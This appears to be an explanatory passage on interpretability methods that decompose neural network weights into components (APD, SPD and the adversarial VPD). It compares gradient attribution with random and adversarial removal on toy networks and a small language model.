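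One test network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Its weight matrix W has one column per input, and most inputs are zero at any given time. If only the third input is active, the network needs little more than the third column, so the natural components are the five columns. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two components.

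### Choosing components by gradient

Braun and colleagues call their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). On each input x, it gives component c the score

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) × Σ_o (Σ_i P_c,i × ∂f_o/∂θ_i)² )

where f_o is one of the network's d outputs and P_c,i is the component's entry for weight i. The inner sum is the first-order score of the whole component for output o. The rest of the formula takes the root mean square over the outputs, so that a rise in one output can't cancel a fall in another. If removing a component would change two outputs by an estimated 3 and −4, its score is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.5.

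APD then keeps the k highest-scoring components, adds them up and runs the network with only this sum as its weights. It trains the chosen components to reproduce the original network's output. Two other terms in the loss keep the sum of all the components close to θ and penalise components that are more complex than necessary. In practice, APD selects components across a batch of inputs, so k is an average per input and need not be a whole number.

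APD worked on small networks whose correct components were known or could be guessed. In the network with five inputs, the components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns of W, but were on average only 89.3% as long. In another network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, one for each input. APD found a component for each function, and removing half of the components, none related to the active inputs, barely changed the output. But some components also contained part of a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

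These results often required extensive tuning, especially of k. In the network with 100 functions, one input is active at a time on average. With k = 1.28, APD spread the computation for some inputs over several components, while with k = 1, more components implemented two functions each. Braun and colleagues suspected that gradient scores contributed to this sensitivity to tuning, since gradients can become very small, for example in a saturated softmax. They suggested integrated gradients or learned masks as possible remedies.

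A wrong score can do more damage in APD than in pruning, which scores weights that are already fixed. APD trains only the components it selects. If it selects the wrong component for an input, that component learns to do the job of the one it displaced, which gets no training on that input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) argue in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that systematic errors in the scores therefore bias the whole decomposition.

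### Testing components by random removal

Their own method, SPD, replaces the gradient score with a learned causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. At each training step, SPD multiplies every component by a random number

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between intact and completely removed. With g = 0.95, SPD can shrink the component by at most 5%. The network has to produce its original output despite these changes. Setting every g to 1 would make this trivial, so the loss also includes a penalty, the sum of all the values of gᵖ, where p is a positive constant. A very small neural network for each component predicts g from how strongly the input activates that component.

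The backup function min(1, w₁ + w₂) shows why SPD removes components in combination. If each weight is a separate component and both again equal 1, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both look unimportant. But if both have g = 0, SPD may draw multipliers of 0.2 and 0.3 for them, which lowers the output to 0.5. Half of all such draws lower the output below 1. If g is 1 for the first weight, the output stays at 1 whatever multiplier the second gets, so SPD can treat one of the two as unimportant but not both.

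SPD could also keep half of each weight. With g = ½ for both, the multipliers always add up to at least 1, so the output never falls. Training favors the solution with the lower penalty. If p is below 1, that is keeping one whole weight. With p = 2, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for most of their networks, the penalty is 1 for one whole weight and only ½ for two halves.

The table compares three measures on the toy functions, again with each weight as its own component. The last column gives the lowest values of g that always preserve the output.

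| Toy function | First-order scores | Removal effects | Lowest causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series, w₁·w₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Backup, min(1, w₁ + w₂) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | any two values that add up to 1 |
| Saturation, min(1, w), w = 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Causal importance therefore does not estimate the removal effect. In the backup function, a weight can have g = 1 even though removing it alone does nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about networks that repair themselves after damage. In the saturation function, g is ½ because the weight can shrink by half without harm, but removing it eliminates the whole output. Causal importance also does not rank the necessary components by the size of their effects, since all three weights in w₁w₂ + 0.7w₃ need g = 1.

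SPD still uses gradients to train the components and the networks that predict g, but it computes them after shrinking the components, which avoids saturation. In the saturation function, for example, multiplying the weight by 0.3 reduces it to 0.6, where the slope is 1. An integrated score also uses gradients computed away from the trained weights, but only along one path, while SPD's random multipliers produce many combinations of shrunken components.

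Removing components in every combination also rules out an uninformative decomposition, in which each training input has its own component that produces the right output by itself, and one more component makes the sum equal θ. The network would need only one component per input, but the components would reveal nothing about how it works. Random removal usually detects this, because the components made for other inputs stay partly in place and disturb the output. The same rule keeps pairs of components that cancel. If the output is w₁ − w₂ and both weights equal 1, removing one weight changes the output, so both need g = 1. A pruning method that selects weights jointly would delete the pair, because removing both leaves the output unchanged.

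### Did dropping gradient scores make the difference?

SPD successfully decomposed several toy networks on which APD had failed or struggled. The table gives the average length of the components as a percentage of the correct components' length.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs squeezed into 2 numbers | right directions, 89.3% | right directions, 99.3% |
| 40 inputs squeezed into 10 numbers | right directions, 93.5% | right directions, 101.0% |
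| The same two networks with an extra identity matrix in the middle | failed | right directions, 99.2% and 103.1% |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | one component per function, some mixed | one component per function in the input weights |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons in two layers | the same, with more mixing | the same as in one layer |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | struggled | the same as in one layer |

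SPD also needed less tuning, although its results on the networks with two and three layers depended on the random seed. For the network with 100 functions in one layer, APD split the neurons' output weights into about 100 components, while SPD found 50 that nearly always act together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single mechanism. They were unsure which answer was correct before they ran SPD, so this case is weaker evidence than the others.

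These results don't show how much of APD's trouble came from gradient scores, because SPD also changed several other things. SPD has no k to choose, and its training adjusts every component on nearly every input instead of only the selected ones. It also replaces the complexity penalty, which had tended to shrink the components, with a restriction that each component be a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors, like the pieces in AdaLoRA. Bushnaq and colleagues hypothesize that most of these changes, along with the end of gradient scoring, help make SPD more robust, but they didn't test them separately.

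Some evidence points to causes other than gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's treatment of the output weights to a poor choice of k. Braun and colleagues had found that restricting APD's components to rank one in each layer almost completely solved the problem of mixed and divided functions in the two-layer network, even though APD still chose components by gradient. A direct test would score each component by removing it and leave the rest of APD unchanged. With 130 components, as in the one-layer network, this would take only 130 extra forward passes per input.

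### Searching for the most damaging removal

Random removal can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. Suppose a network has 10,000 supposedly unimportant components, and removing any one of them changes the output by 0.001. Removal raises the output for half of them and lowers it for the rest. When the components are scaled by random multipliers, these changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.03. Removing only the 5,000 components whose removal lowers the output moves it by 5.

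*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for harmful combinations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to adjust the multipliers, keeping each between g and 1, so that the network's output differs as much as possible from the original. VPD then trains the components and their causal importances to keep the output close to the original under both these multipliers and random ones.

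They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. The decomposition covers the attention and MLP matrices and has 9,972 components in active use. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) have a causal importance above zero at a given position in the text.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

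| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The few components that VPD selects therefore account for most of the model's behaviour, but leaving out the rest noticeably worsens its performance. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with features that are rarely active. Replacing the MLP layers with VPD's components degraded the model less than replacing them with transcoders, for the same number of active parts. VPD had no clear advantage when they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, but it still performed better on tests that differed from its training.

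The decomposition holds up only under a limited search. The divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. If these figures use natural logarithms and take the original model as the reference, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Removing only components that VPD rates as unimportant can therefore make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

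Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD should become more robust, but not completely robust. As in the example with 10,000 components, a long enough search can add up many tiny effects that would never matter in normal use, and treating all those components as important would make the decomposition useless. They suggest making VPD robust enough to withstand the removals researchers want to perform, but they have no general rule for how robust that is.

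Decomposition also takes far more computation than scoring. A first-order score needs a few passes through a trained network, while VPD has to train thousands of components and a separate transformer that predicts their causal importance. Rank-one components reduce the memory required. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a rank-one component has 1,536 numbers, while a full-size component has 589,824. APD's components could span every matrix in the network, so each could take up as much memory as the network itself. Even so, nobody had decomposed a whole language model before VPD, and the model it decomposed is tiny by current standards.

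### Gradients between components

Causal importance identifies the components the model needs on an input, but not how they work together. To trace this, VPD goes back to gradients. It scores the influence of component c′ on a later component c as

(∂a_c/∂a_c′) × a_c′ × g_c′

where a is a component's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the input. The first two factors are the familiar activation times gradient, and the third reduces the influence of components that aren't causally important. When computing the gradient, VPD blocks all routes through other components, so the score covers only the direct effect of c′ on c.

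Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces a possibly nonlinear interaction to a single number, which is valid only near the current input and can be too small if a softmax is saturated. A preliminary analysis, which they don't consider definitive, suggests that interactions between MLP components are simpler than they might have been. Errors in these scores do less harm than errors in APD's scores, because VPD computes its scores after training, when they can't change the components.

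In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components needed for this prediction in two ways. The first search required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial removal of the other components. The second only required it to hold when they multiplied each component by its causal importance. The table gives the probability of "her" under three tests for the components each search found.

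| Search | Components found | Multiplied by causal importance | Random multipliers | Adversarial multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without either | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six components are enough to produce the answer, but other components can push the model towards different words, and the six leave out the components that counteract this. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers use masks to find important parts without adversarial removal. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues could have a similar problem, since it replaces all the discarded connections together and doesn't search for harmful combinations.

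The gradient scores were useful in this case. The six components are almost exactly those with the strongest links in the two main routes through the larger set. One route carries the information that the princess is female, and the other responds to the verb. Removing the component with the strongest direct link to "her" changed the model's top prediction to "his", which confirmed the highest gradient score. The other 144 components are harder to judge. Some may matter only under combinations of removals that nobody would try without an adversarial search. The set is also probably incomplete, because four steps of that search lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443 even with all 150 components in place.
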